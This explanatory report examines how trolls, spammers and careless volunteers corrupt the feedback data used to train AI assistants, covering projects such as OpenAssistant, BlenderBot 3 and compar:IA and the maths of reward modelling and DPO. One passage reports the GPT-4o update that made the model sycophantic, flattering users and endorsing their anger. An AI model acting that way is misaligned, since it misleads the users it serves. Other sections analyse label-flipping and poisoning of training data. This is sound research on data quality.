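# Trolling, spam and low-effort contributions in open volunteer feedback collection

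## How volunteer feedback trains a model and where bad contributions enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT begin as language models, programs that predict how a text continues. Given a question, a raw language model may answer it or may add more questions like it. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, which it learns to imitate, and on people's judgments of which answers are better. The large companies mostly buy this material. Open projects, universities and at least one government collect it from volunteers, members of the public who write, rate or rank without pay. Companies also gather reactions from their chatbots' users.

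Feedback collection that is open to anyone attracts some bad contributions. Trolls deliberately submit bad text or wrong labels, as a joke or to do damage. Other people send spam, meaning messages that are unrelated to the task or useless in the dataset, or make low-effort contributions, such as clicking at random, ranking answers they never read, or pasting replies from elsewhere. The harm depends a good deal on where a bad contribution enters, because typed answers and clicks reach the finished model by different routes.

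An early warning came from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. After users fed it racist remarks, it produced racist remarks too, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is a poor guide to the present risk because little stood between a stranger's message and its next reply. Developers now collect data first and train in separate rounds, which gives a project time to screen contributions. For instance, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes five major updates to the GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new training and a set of tests before release.

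### Three channels

In an annotation project, volunteers visit a website to make training data. The main example is OpenAssistant, an open-source effort around the non-profit LAION. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but 8,576 of them written by people. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply to one as the assistant, continue a conversation as the user, label someone else's message, or rank several replies to the same prompt. The site stored the messages as trees, with an opening prompt at the root, alternative replies beneath it, and further replies beneath those. Any path down from the root is a conversation. Unlike in a chatbot conversation, volunteers wrote nearly all the "assistant" messages too, often after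 looking things up.

People come to a public chatbot, by contrast, to use it, and the training data is a by-product. Their reactions are called organic feedback. Meta's BlenderBot 3, which went public in August 2022, put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside its messages. After a thumbs-down, users saw a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam, other), according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the deployment yielded over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part of the data analysed, 31% of users left feedback, and 19% of conversations contained a reaction.

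Other public chatbots ask users to vote between two answers. The French government's compar:IA, open since October 2024, shows replies from two anonymous models side by side, lets the user pick one, and then reveals the models' names. It had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions in the consolidated public release as of July. *Search Arena* (2025) applied the same design to models that search the web and kept roughly 24,000 conversations from a seven-week period, about half of which included a vote.

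The third channel is shared chat logs, which are real conversations with a chatbot that the user agreed to make available. They need not contain any judgment. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot if they explicitly consented to having their conversations collected and shared. Its latest public release has about 3.2 million conversations and runs to July 2025, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). The same survey of datasets covers ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had already shared publicly, presumably without training data in mind. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets people donate their chats, rate them if they like, and delete private ones before anything leaves their computer. The channels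 can overlap. Arena Human Preference 140K, for example, consists of chat logs with votes attached.

### What each kind of data trains

Developers use example conversations as demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning. Training adjusts the model so that each token (a word or part of a word) of the demonstrated answer becomes more probable, given the conversation so far and the answer's earlier tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt out of this calculation, so the model learns from the answers (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

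So the author of a message matters less than which side of the conversation it is on. A silly prompt in an annotation project does little direct harm, though it wastes the time of whoever answers it. In a shared chat log, the volunteer writes the prompts and another model writes the answers, so a troll's influence comes through the replies. A jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model break its own rules, does damage if the chatbot complies and a developer then uses the reply as a demonstration. However, a troll's own lines can become demonstrations when the conversation is balanced small talk, with neither side giving orders. Xu and colleagues point out that developers can use the human side of such conversations directly as the text to imitate.

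Rankings and votes become preference labels, which record that a person judged one answer better than another. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, they had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt and split each ranking into pairs. They then trained a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for an answer.

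The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, so A should win $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88%, of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

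Under this model, the remaining 12% of honest comparisons, about one in eight, go to B even though A's score is clearly higher, so a label that contradicts the scores is not by itself a sign of trolling. Agreement is lower in practice. Ouyang and colleagues' trained and screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning puts it to work. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. In their method, DPO, the score of an answer is

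$$\text{score} = \beta \, (\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{start}})$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the assistant in training gives to the answer, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two together. (The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared.) Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training rule that works on the assistant directly: each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

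Thumbs ratings fit this scheme less neatly, because each one rates a single answer without comparing it to another. Xu and colleagues combined them with paid workers' judgments to train a reward model that rates single messages. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It began rolling the update back within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. The company blamed a combination of changes, which it believed had together weakened its main reward signal, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This can happen without any trolling, so removing bad contributors does not by itself make organic feedback safe to train on.

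### One bad answer and one wrong ranking

Suppose a volunteer on a site like OpenAssistant gets the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and types "Three hours, lid off." The site files the reply in the tree under the prompt. Other volunteers see it in their labelling tasks and can flag it as spam, but they find it funny and let it through. The site may then ask someone else to continue the conversation, and honest people start to write replies beneath the joke. Catching it late wastes their work because, as Köpf and colleagues explain, when moderators delete a message, they also have to delete its descendants, however good they are.

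If the reply survives, whoever trains the model decides whether to use it. Köpf and colleagues trained one version of their assistant only on the top-ranked conversation threads, which would exclude the egg joke as long as the rankers preferred a sensible answer. But they generally recommended fine-tuning on all completed trees, which would include the joke. Training on it shows the model the question and raises the probability of "Three", then of "hours", then of the rest. A single example among thousands changes the model very little, and Lambert expects later training stages to correct some noise of this kind.

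If the same volunteer ranks "three hours" above "seven minutes" without reading either answer, the preference is recorded the wrong way round, which is called a label flip. On OpenAssistant, several people rank the same replies. The project merges their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure based on pairwise majorities, so two careful rankers outvote a careless one. On compar:IA, the person who wrote the prompt is normally the only judge of the two replies, so the flip enters the dataset uncorrected. The filter that Termignon and colleagues describe removes about 5% of conversations, but it looks for personal data and does not detect careless votes.

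A bad ranking does more damage when the list is longer. Ranking four answers in exactly reverse order produces six wrong pairs, and ranking nine that way produces 36.

Training a reward model on the flipped pair raises the score of "three hours" and lowers that of "seven minutes". Thousands of other pairs also update the same model, mostly in the right direction, and the flip affects the assistant only through the final scores. DPO trains the assistant directly on the pairs, so the flipped pair raises the probability of the worse text relative to the better one. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders against the label, so a flip on an easy question causes a larger update than an honest label that the model already matches.

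Still, a flip can only choose between answers that a person or model has already written. A troll can get new content into a model more directly by writing a demonstration, because training makes the troll's own words more probable. OpenAssistant was more exposed to this than most projects, because its volunteers also wrote the answers that its reward models learned to rank. InstructGPT's labellers instead ranked the output of the model being trained. Köpf and colleagues suspected that this difference partly explained why reinforcement learning brought them smaller and less uniform gains than OpenAI had reported.

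### What changes when nobody is paid

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. An employer like this can refuse bad work or end a contract. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, alongside a growing share of preference labels from AI models. Buyers still have to enforce quality when they are paying for the data. According to Lambert, they expect to throw out much of the early batches, and some vendors have delivered what they promised only under threat of legal or financial action.

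A volunteer project can withhold access, points or standing from bad contributors, but not pay. These penalties work only on people who want what is withheld and whom the project can recognise, and often it can't recognise them. Compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so a troll who returns the next day looks like a new person. Search Arena asked users to accept its terms of service but not to log in. By contrast, each prompt that OpenAI's customers submitted came with a user ID, which let Ouyang and colleagues cap the number at 200 per user and keep each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data. Without some lasting identity, one busy person can fill a dataset unnoticed. Even in OpenAssistant, which had accounts, a small number of contributors supplied a significant share of the messages.

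Projects accept these weaknesses for good reasons. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid annotation is expensive and the pool of workers may be small. Members of the public also ask about what they actually want to know, and not requiring a login brings in people who would never register.

Volunteers' motives vary more than those of paid staff. Köpf and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's contributors through the project's chat server and received 270 responses. Over 95% of respondents were glad to have taken part, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. As the researchers acknowledge, the people who answer such a survey are the committed ones, so the results provide almost no information about trolls. Ju and colleagues expect a public chatbot to attract engaged helpers, people who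 barely care, and people intent on making it misbehave.

Voters on compar:IA receive no pay, rankings or badges. Termignon and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that the votes therefore reflect spontaneous engagement. The lack of pay does remove one reason to click through comparisons at random. But schools and universities use the site widely, and the French digital-skills platform PIX, which has built compar:IA into its AI curriculum, was expected to bring it more than 1.5 million students in 2026. A student who votes because a lesson requires it is hardly spontaneous, and has much the same reason as a bored paid worker to click and move on.

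## Kinds of bad contribution and the errors each produces

A prankster who gives wrong labels on purpose and a student who clicks through a lesson without reading add different numbers of errors to a dataset, and they make them on different items. Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to measure how such errors affect a model. Contributors submit chat messages and mark each one safe or unsafe, which is a simpler task than comparing an assistant's answers. A small language model then learns from these labels to recognise abusive messages. The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000 written by paid workers, of which a tenth are unsafe. Half of the collection is ordinary messages, and the workers wrote the other half to be hard for a classifier, for instance by being abusive without using rude words.

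The researchers had reliable labels for these messages, so they could simulate different kinds of contributor by altering the labels. A *helper* submits ordinary messages and labels them correctly. A *troll* submits ordinary messages and flips the labels, marking safe messages unsafe and unsafe ones safe. A *master troll* does the same with difficult messages. In the main experiments, both flip only 80% of their labels, because the researchers expected most trolls to troll only some of the time. A *lazy troll* gives random labels, also on 80% of messages. A *safe troll* marks everything safe, and an *unsafe troll* marks everything unsafe. A *gaslight troll* submits only difficult, unsafe messages and marks them all safe.

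The word "troll" doesn't always imply bad intent here, since a lazy troll may mean no harm. Someone who presses the same button every time may be trying to sabotage the data or may just want to finish.

### Counting the wrong labels

A transition matrix gives the probability that a contributor records each possible label, given the true label. In the matrices below, rows are true labels and columns are recorded labels, both ordered safe, then unsafe.

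$$
\text{helper} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad
\text{full flipper} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad
\text{random clicker} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The top right entry is the chance of marking a safe message unsafe, and the bottom left entry is the chance of marking an unsafe message safe. If 10 of 100 messages are unsafe, the expected number of wrong labels is 90 times the top right entry plus 10 times the bottom left. That comes to 0 for the helper, 100 for the full flipper and 45 + 5 = 50 for the random clicker.

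The full flipper makes twice as many errors as the random clicker but destroys less information. Anyone who knew that a contributor flipped every label could reverse them all and recover the true labels. The random clicker's two rows are identical, so the recorded label gives no information about the true one. When every contributor in SafetyMix flipped half of their labels, the classifier's error was about 50%, no better than guessing.

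The table shows the same calculation for each SafetyMix type. It also shows the measured error of a classifier trained without filtering when half the contributors were of that type and the other half were helpers.

| Contributor | Wrong labels per 100 messages | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| Helper (no trolls present) | 0 | 4% |
| Troll | 72 + 8 = 80 | 31% |
| Master troll | 72 + 8 = 80 | 29% |
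| Lazy troll | 36 + 4 = 40 | 16% |
| Safe troll | 0 + 10 = 10 | 21% |
| Unsafe troll | 90 + 0 = 90 | 22% |
| Gaslight troll | 100 (all 100 messages are unsafe) | 21% |

Trolls did more damage than lazy trolls, as expected from their numbers of wrong labels. But safe trolls, with 10 wrong labels, did almost exactly as much damage as unsafe trolls, with 90, because Ju and colleagues scored the classifier by averaging its error rates on safe and unsafe messages. By that measure, a classifier that labelled everything safe would have an error of 50%, even though nine in ten messages are safe. When half the contributors are safe trolls, half of the unsafe messages are mislabelled and all the safe ones are labelled correctly. With unsafe trolls, half of the safe messages are mislabelled instead, so the average share of wrong labels across the two classes is 25% in both cases. That average is 40%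 for trolls and 20% for lazy trolls, so the four types rank in the same order by this average as by the damage they did.

A project that collects labels for something rare, such as abuse, should count errors separately for each class. Even if only 5% of all labels are wrong, as would happen here if half the contributors were safe trolls, half the examples of the rare class may be mislabelled.

Gaslight trolls are an exception to the pattern. They mislabel about 91% of the unsafe messages in the mixture, which gives an average of about 45% across the safe and unsafe classes, yet the error was only 21%. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be because gaslight trolls add no mislabelled safe messages. The test probably also understates the harm, since it used ordinary messages and the gaslight trolls had mislabelled difficult ones.

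Trolls increase the error partly by reducing the amount of usable data. Removing their mislabelled messages, identified from the researchers' own record, still left an error of 8%. The loss of data accounts for about 4 of the 27 percentage points that trolls added.

These figures are better for comparing behaviours than for predicting what will happen to a real dataset. The researchers limited each training set to about 200 messages to make the task hard enough, and few projects expect half their contributors to be trolls.

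For preference labels there is no fixed right answer to flip, only a better and a worse one by some set of scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, handle this by giving each worker a competence number $\beta$ between −1 and 1, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

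When two answers have scores of 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, an ideal worker ($\beta = 1$) chooses the better one 88% of the time. A half-attentive worker ($\beta = 0.5$) chooses it 73% of the time, a random spammer ($\beta = 0$) 50%, and an adversary ($\beta = -1$) 12%. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer also has an estimated $\beta$ near 0, provided the site places the answers at random.

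### Bad faith, carelessness and honest disagreement

Matrices and competence numbers describe what people do but not why. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) sorts poor votes on open comparison sites by cause. Adversarial voters want a particular model to win. Apathetic voters have no reason to take care. Arbitrary votes come from people doing their best with a question that has no clear winner. A project would want to block adversarial voters and discourage apathetic ones, but Zhao and colleagues argue for keeping arbitrary votes, which are evidence that two models perform about equally well.

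Careless answers can be hard to recognise. In survey research, careless responding means answering without regard to the content of the question, intentionally or not. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* notes that these answers often follow a pattern, such as 1-2-3-4-5 repeated down the page, and that people cannot produce truly random sequences.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) found similar evidence among real spammers. Of the 22 datasets it considered, only two were still available with the spammers' answers included: a set of safety ratings and a survey of paid online workers about their jobs. Most of the people whom quality checks had marked as spammers gave answers distributed much like everyone else's. Those who stood out were *less* random than honest raters because they gave nearly the same answer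 every time, so they resemble SafetyMix's safe troll more than its lazy troll. Volunteers may behave differently from these paid workers, who had a reason to finish quickly. Still, a project that looks only for erratic labels would probably miss much of its spam. Projects would also help later research by keeping the contributions they reject.

Honest disagreement is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments in two preference datasets where several paid annotators had judged each pair of answers. Not counting ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. For example, they disagreed over two replies, one of 356 words and one of 53, to someone asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements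 the researchers classified in the two datasets. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or mind less than others, played a part in 14% and 24%.

Even careful contributors can disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell below 0 on some points.

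People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten paid participants compared answers to their own past questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but about a third of the preferences did not hold after three days, even though the participants had good reason to know what they wanted from an answer.

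### Labels with no preference behind them

A transition matrix assumes that there is a true label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels express no preference. They draw on research into opinion surveys, starting with a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondents held no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

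Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, so a different wording may produce a different answer. A measurement artifact occurs when the person misunderstands or misreads the task. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated.

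To look for these, they searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated the same exchange more than once with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. In one of these, an annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings, beginning with "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100, a range they thought nothing in a greeting could justify. They attributed 14 cases to constructed preferences. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

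The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most ratings are empty. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about. Inattention is an obvious alternative explanation, particularly for a correct factual answer that one person rated at 89 and at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the kind of content. This is a fair argument that inattention is not the whole explanation, but it can't show whether inattention caused the inconsistency in any individual case.

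*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their answers. The experiment was based on earlier psychology research in which people chose between two photographs of faces. The researchers secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most people did not notice the swap, an effect known as choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 paid annotators, all with approval rates of at least 95% on earlier work. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The annotators did not report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

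In 21% of the swaps, the annotator's explanation praised details found only in the substituted answer. Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to trace to either answer, along the lines of "Good response. I like it". But 34.5% described the answer the annotator had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. These annotators evidently remembered something about their choice and had reasons for it, so a missed swap does not prove that the annotator had no preference.

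Some annotators may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, and the page made it hard to catch by showing only one answer. Language models, not people, coded most of the explanations. Most importantly, Wu swapped the choices after people had made them, so the 91% measures how poorly people monitor a recorded choice and does not directly measure how many labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong. Wu's separate experiment on training with flipped labels addresses the damage from wrong labels. For a volunteer project, asking people to confirm or explain an earlier vote is therefore a weak check on whether they meant it.

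### Why a single odd label cannot show the cause

Suppose that 90% of a site's voters are honest, 8% click at random and 2% deliberately choose the worse answer. They compare two answers with scores of 3 and 1. Under the formula above, honest voters choose the lower-scoring answer 12% of the time, random clickers 50% and saboteurs 88%. Multiplying each rate by the group's share of voters gives 10.7, 4.0 and 1.8 votes for that answer per 100 cast. A vote for the lower-scoring answer therefore has about a 65% chance of being honest, a 24% chance of being random and an 11% chance of being sabotage. Discarding all these votes would mostly remove honest ones, even though a saboteur is far more likely than an honest voter to choose the lower-scoring answer.

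More votes from the same person help a great deal. If someone makes ten such comparisons and goes against the scores in eight, the same calculation makes an honest voter who shares the majority's taste very unlikely, and a random clicker and a saboteur about equally likely. But a person with different taste can also go against the majority repeatedly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method for reversing the labels of consistently contrary annotators, but warns that this could override valid minority preferences. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) also show that standard statistical models can misclassify good annotators who systematically disagree as bad ones. When only a few people from a minority group label an item, there may be too little data to tell their disagreement from spam.

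Asking annotators for reasons can separate mistakes from disagreement, but it takes more work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and write a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them, and no longer endorsed about 11% of their own. One annotator had decided that a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted a claim that the item could cost as much as $5. Nothing in the original label showed that this was a mistake, but the annotator rejected the reasoning in the second round, while two others accepted it.

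That procedure took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Repeating a few items takes less time and can reveal unstable answers, but it doesn't show whether the contributor had no preference or briefly stopped paying attention. Both methods also require the site to recognise returning contributors.

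## How common bad contributions are

Published rates of bad contributions run from 0.4% to about a third. Much of that spread comes from what each project counted (accounts, votes, messages or whole conversations) and how strict its test was. None of the figures measures deliberate trolling, because nobody recorded contributors' motives. Checking a few hundred contributions by hand will usually give a project a better estimate of its own rate than these published figures.

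### Rejected messages in OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* provides the fullest count for an annotation project. It covers the site's data up to 5 November 2023 and contains 208,584 messages, of which 19,296 (9.3%) failed review or were deleted.

Some of the deleted messages were good. OpenAssistant lists wrong language tags, along with low quality, as a frequent reason for deletion, so the total can include a sensible Spanish answer labelled as English. The release gives no breakdown by cause. A first release, in April 2023, also included a file of rejected messages, but the documentation gave no count for it, so the published figures don't show whether the rate rose or fell.

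The 9.3% also leaves out bad messages that the reviewers missed or tolerated. They judged whether a message was obvious spam or trolling separately from its quality, so a lazy but relevant answer could pass with a low quality score. Köpf and colleagues tried hard to prevent copied answers, but concede that some users may have automated their entries. A fluent pasted answer would probably be among the 189,288 accepted messages.

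Counting conversations gives different figures. Of the release's 70,642 conversation trees, the site aborted 1,708 (2.4%) for low-quality messages, and moderators halted another 3,089 (4.4%). But 44,550 of the trees were single prompts still waiting in a lottery for a chance to continue, and 7,441 more were unfinished at other stages. Among the 18,651 trees that had ended, the site had aborted 9% and moderators had halted 17%. These higher percentages better reflect how often conversations were stopped before completion, but they are no better as a measure of trolling, because OpenAssistant does not list the moderators' reasons.

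The file of finished conversations is also worth checking before training on the release. OpenAssistant describes it as free of spam and deleted messages, but the accompanying statistics list 4,376 deletions and only 129,517 accepted messages out of 135,174. Each message has a deletion field and a review field, so it is easy to filter on both.

### Bad messages to BlenderBot 3

Meta paid online workers to judge samples of BlenderBot 3's conversations because the chatbot had no volunteer reviewers. According to Ju and colleagues, the workers rated 31% of the human messages in an early sample from 2022 as poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, incorrect, rude or otherwise bad. They rated 42% of these poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, as rude or inappropriate.

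Xu and colleagues later had three raters judge each of 7,172 human messages from August to November 2022, and the majority decided. The result was similar, with 33.6% rated bad. Only 10.3% of all messages were inappropriate. Another 10.7% ignored what the bot had just said, 5.7% made no sense, 4.6% were off topic and 2.4% were repetitive. Most of this is hardly trolling, since people who chat for fun have no obligation to answer a bot's questions.

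Xu and colleagues also describe about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but they classified conversations, not people. They called a conversation adversarial if the live chatbot's safety classifier, which flags offensive or unsafe messages, flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) were adversarial, and these contained 29% of the human messages.

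The researchers themselves call the split relatively arbitrary. It also treats short and long conversations differently. The average conversation had about 23 messages, counting both sides. In a conversation of 19 messages, one flag is enough to exceed 5%, but a conversation of 23 needs two. With a 2% cut-off, one flag is enough in any conversation shorter than 50 messages, and with a 1% cut-off, in any shorter than 100. The researchers repeated their counts with both of these lower cut-offs:

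| Cut-off | Adversarial conversations | Inappropriate human messages in adversarial conversations | Inappropriate human messages in standard conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% flagged | 60,128 (26%) | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| More than 2% flagged | 94,513 (42%) | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| More than 1% flagged | 106,908 (47%) | 16.2% | 2.6% |

At the 1% cut-off, the adversarial group must include nearly every conversation with any flag. Its conversations averaged 31 messages, against 16 in the standard group, partly because longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. Even at the 5% cut-off, fewer than a quarter of the human messages in adversarial conversations were inappropriate. The "30% of users" figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people came to cause trouble. A fairer summary is that the classifier flagged at least one message in a little under half of the conversations,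 and more than 5% of messages in about a quarter of them.

The classifier also made many mistakes on these conversations, scoring 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A version that the researchers retrained on labelled data from the deployment scored 98. The comparison somewhat understates the old version's performance, because it had already kept the unsafe replies it recognised out of the conversations, but the low score is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the adversarial group.

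### Bad messages and bad feedback

Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its replies honestly. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked outside raters to make their own judgments of replies that users had liked or flagged. The raters judged all 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, and samples of 1,390 to 6,207 replies from each of the other groups. The last two columns use the 5% cut-off.

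| User's reaction | Replies with that reaction | Raters called good | Good, standard conversations | Good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

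Users' complaints were more informative than their likes, even though raters disagreed with the complaints more often. Raters agreed with 89.7% of the likes, but most of the bot's replies were good, so a user who pressed thumbs-up at random would have agreed with the raters about 83% of the time, only about 7 points less. Raters approved of 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, but they called the other 54% bad, about three times the 17.5% rate among replies with no reaction.

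Feedback from adversarial conversations was somewhat worse. The rate for liked replies was 4 points above the rate for unrated replies, compared with 7 points in standard conversations. Raters agreed with half of the "inappropriate" flags, compared with 56% in standard conversations. They agreed slightly more often with the other three complaints, though this may only be because the bot gave more bad replies in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these conversations was probably genuine, which seems right. Removing all ratings from anyone who swore at the bot would have discarded a good deal of useful data.

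Positive feedback from hostile users may deserve more suspicion than their complaints. In two collections of real chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found slightly more toxic language in prompts that led to positive feedback than in randomly chosen prompts. This may be because some people praise a chatbot for going along with them.

The raters disagreed with about 30% of all the likes and complaints, when the rows of the table are weighted by size. This is not an error rate, because an outside rater can't know what the user wanted. Honest people can also produce a similar rate of disagreement. OpenAI's trained InstructGPT labellers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons, though their task was different.

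Sincere feedback can also be wrong for general training. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from what people typed to chatbots. They give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A language model classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. Counting every personal request as noise would therefore label more than half of the feedback as bad, even though most of these users had just said what they wanted.

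### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures on bad contributions come mainly from sites where visitors vote between two answers. Many of these sites are modelled on Chatbot Arena, a large public site. Zhao and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that they could not estimate the share of apathetic voters on Chatbot Arena because nobody had studied how its average user behaves. Some newer sites have published partial figures.

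The most recent figures come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people compared assistants that AI agents had trained. Visitors voted online and at a language-model conference in October 2026. The researchers rejected votes cast too fast for the voter to have read both answers, along with every vote from browsers that mostly failed this test. They also removed other noisy votes and did not count their own. In the first round they filtered out 394 of 1,685 votes (23%). In the second, on the same site a few weeks later and with the same checks, they filtered out 125 of 1,444 (9%), so the first round's rate would have been a poor forecast of the second's.

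Huang and colleagues also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Someone clicking at random would fail at least half the time, so failure rates of 2% and 4% suggest that random clickers cast at most roughly 4% and 7% of the votes. These estimates are very rough because they rest on only two and six failures. Many of the rejected votes may have come from people who skimmed, since a glance is enough to spot an off-topic answer but may not be enough to choose between two decent ones.

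A much lower figure comes from Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, a site where people compare 3D objects generated from images. Voters log in, and a statistical test flags accounts whose votes depart too far from the consensus. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, or 0.38%. (The paper gives the share of authentic users as 99.75%, but these counts imply 99.62%.)

The test flags an account only if honest voting would produce such a record less than once in 100,000 times. The median user cast eight votes. If honest voters agree with the consensus 70% of the time, the chance that one would disagree with it on all eight is $0.3^8$, or about 7 in 100,000, so the test could not flag a median user even for disagreeing every time. A random clicker, who agrees half the time, would typically need more than 100 votes to be caught, and only 3.7% of users cast more than 50. The 0.38% is therefore a lower bound on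 persistent, heavy manipulation and provides almost no information about carelessness.

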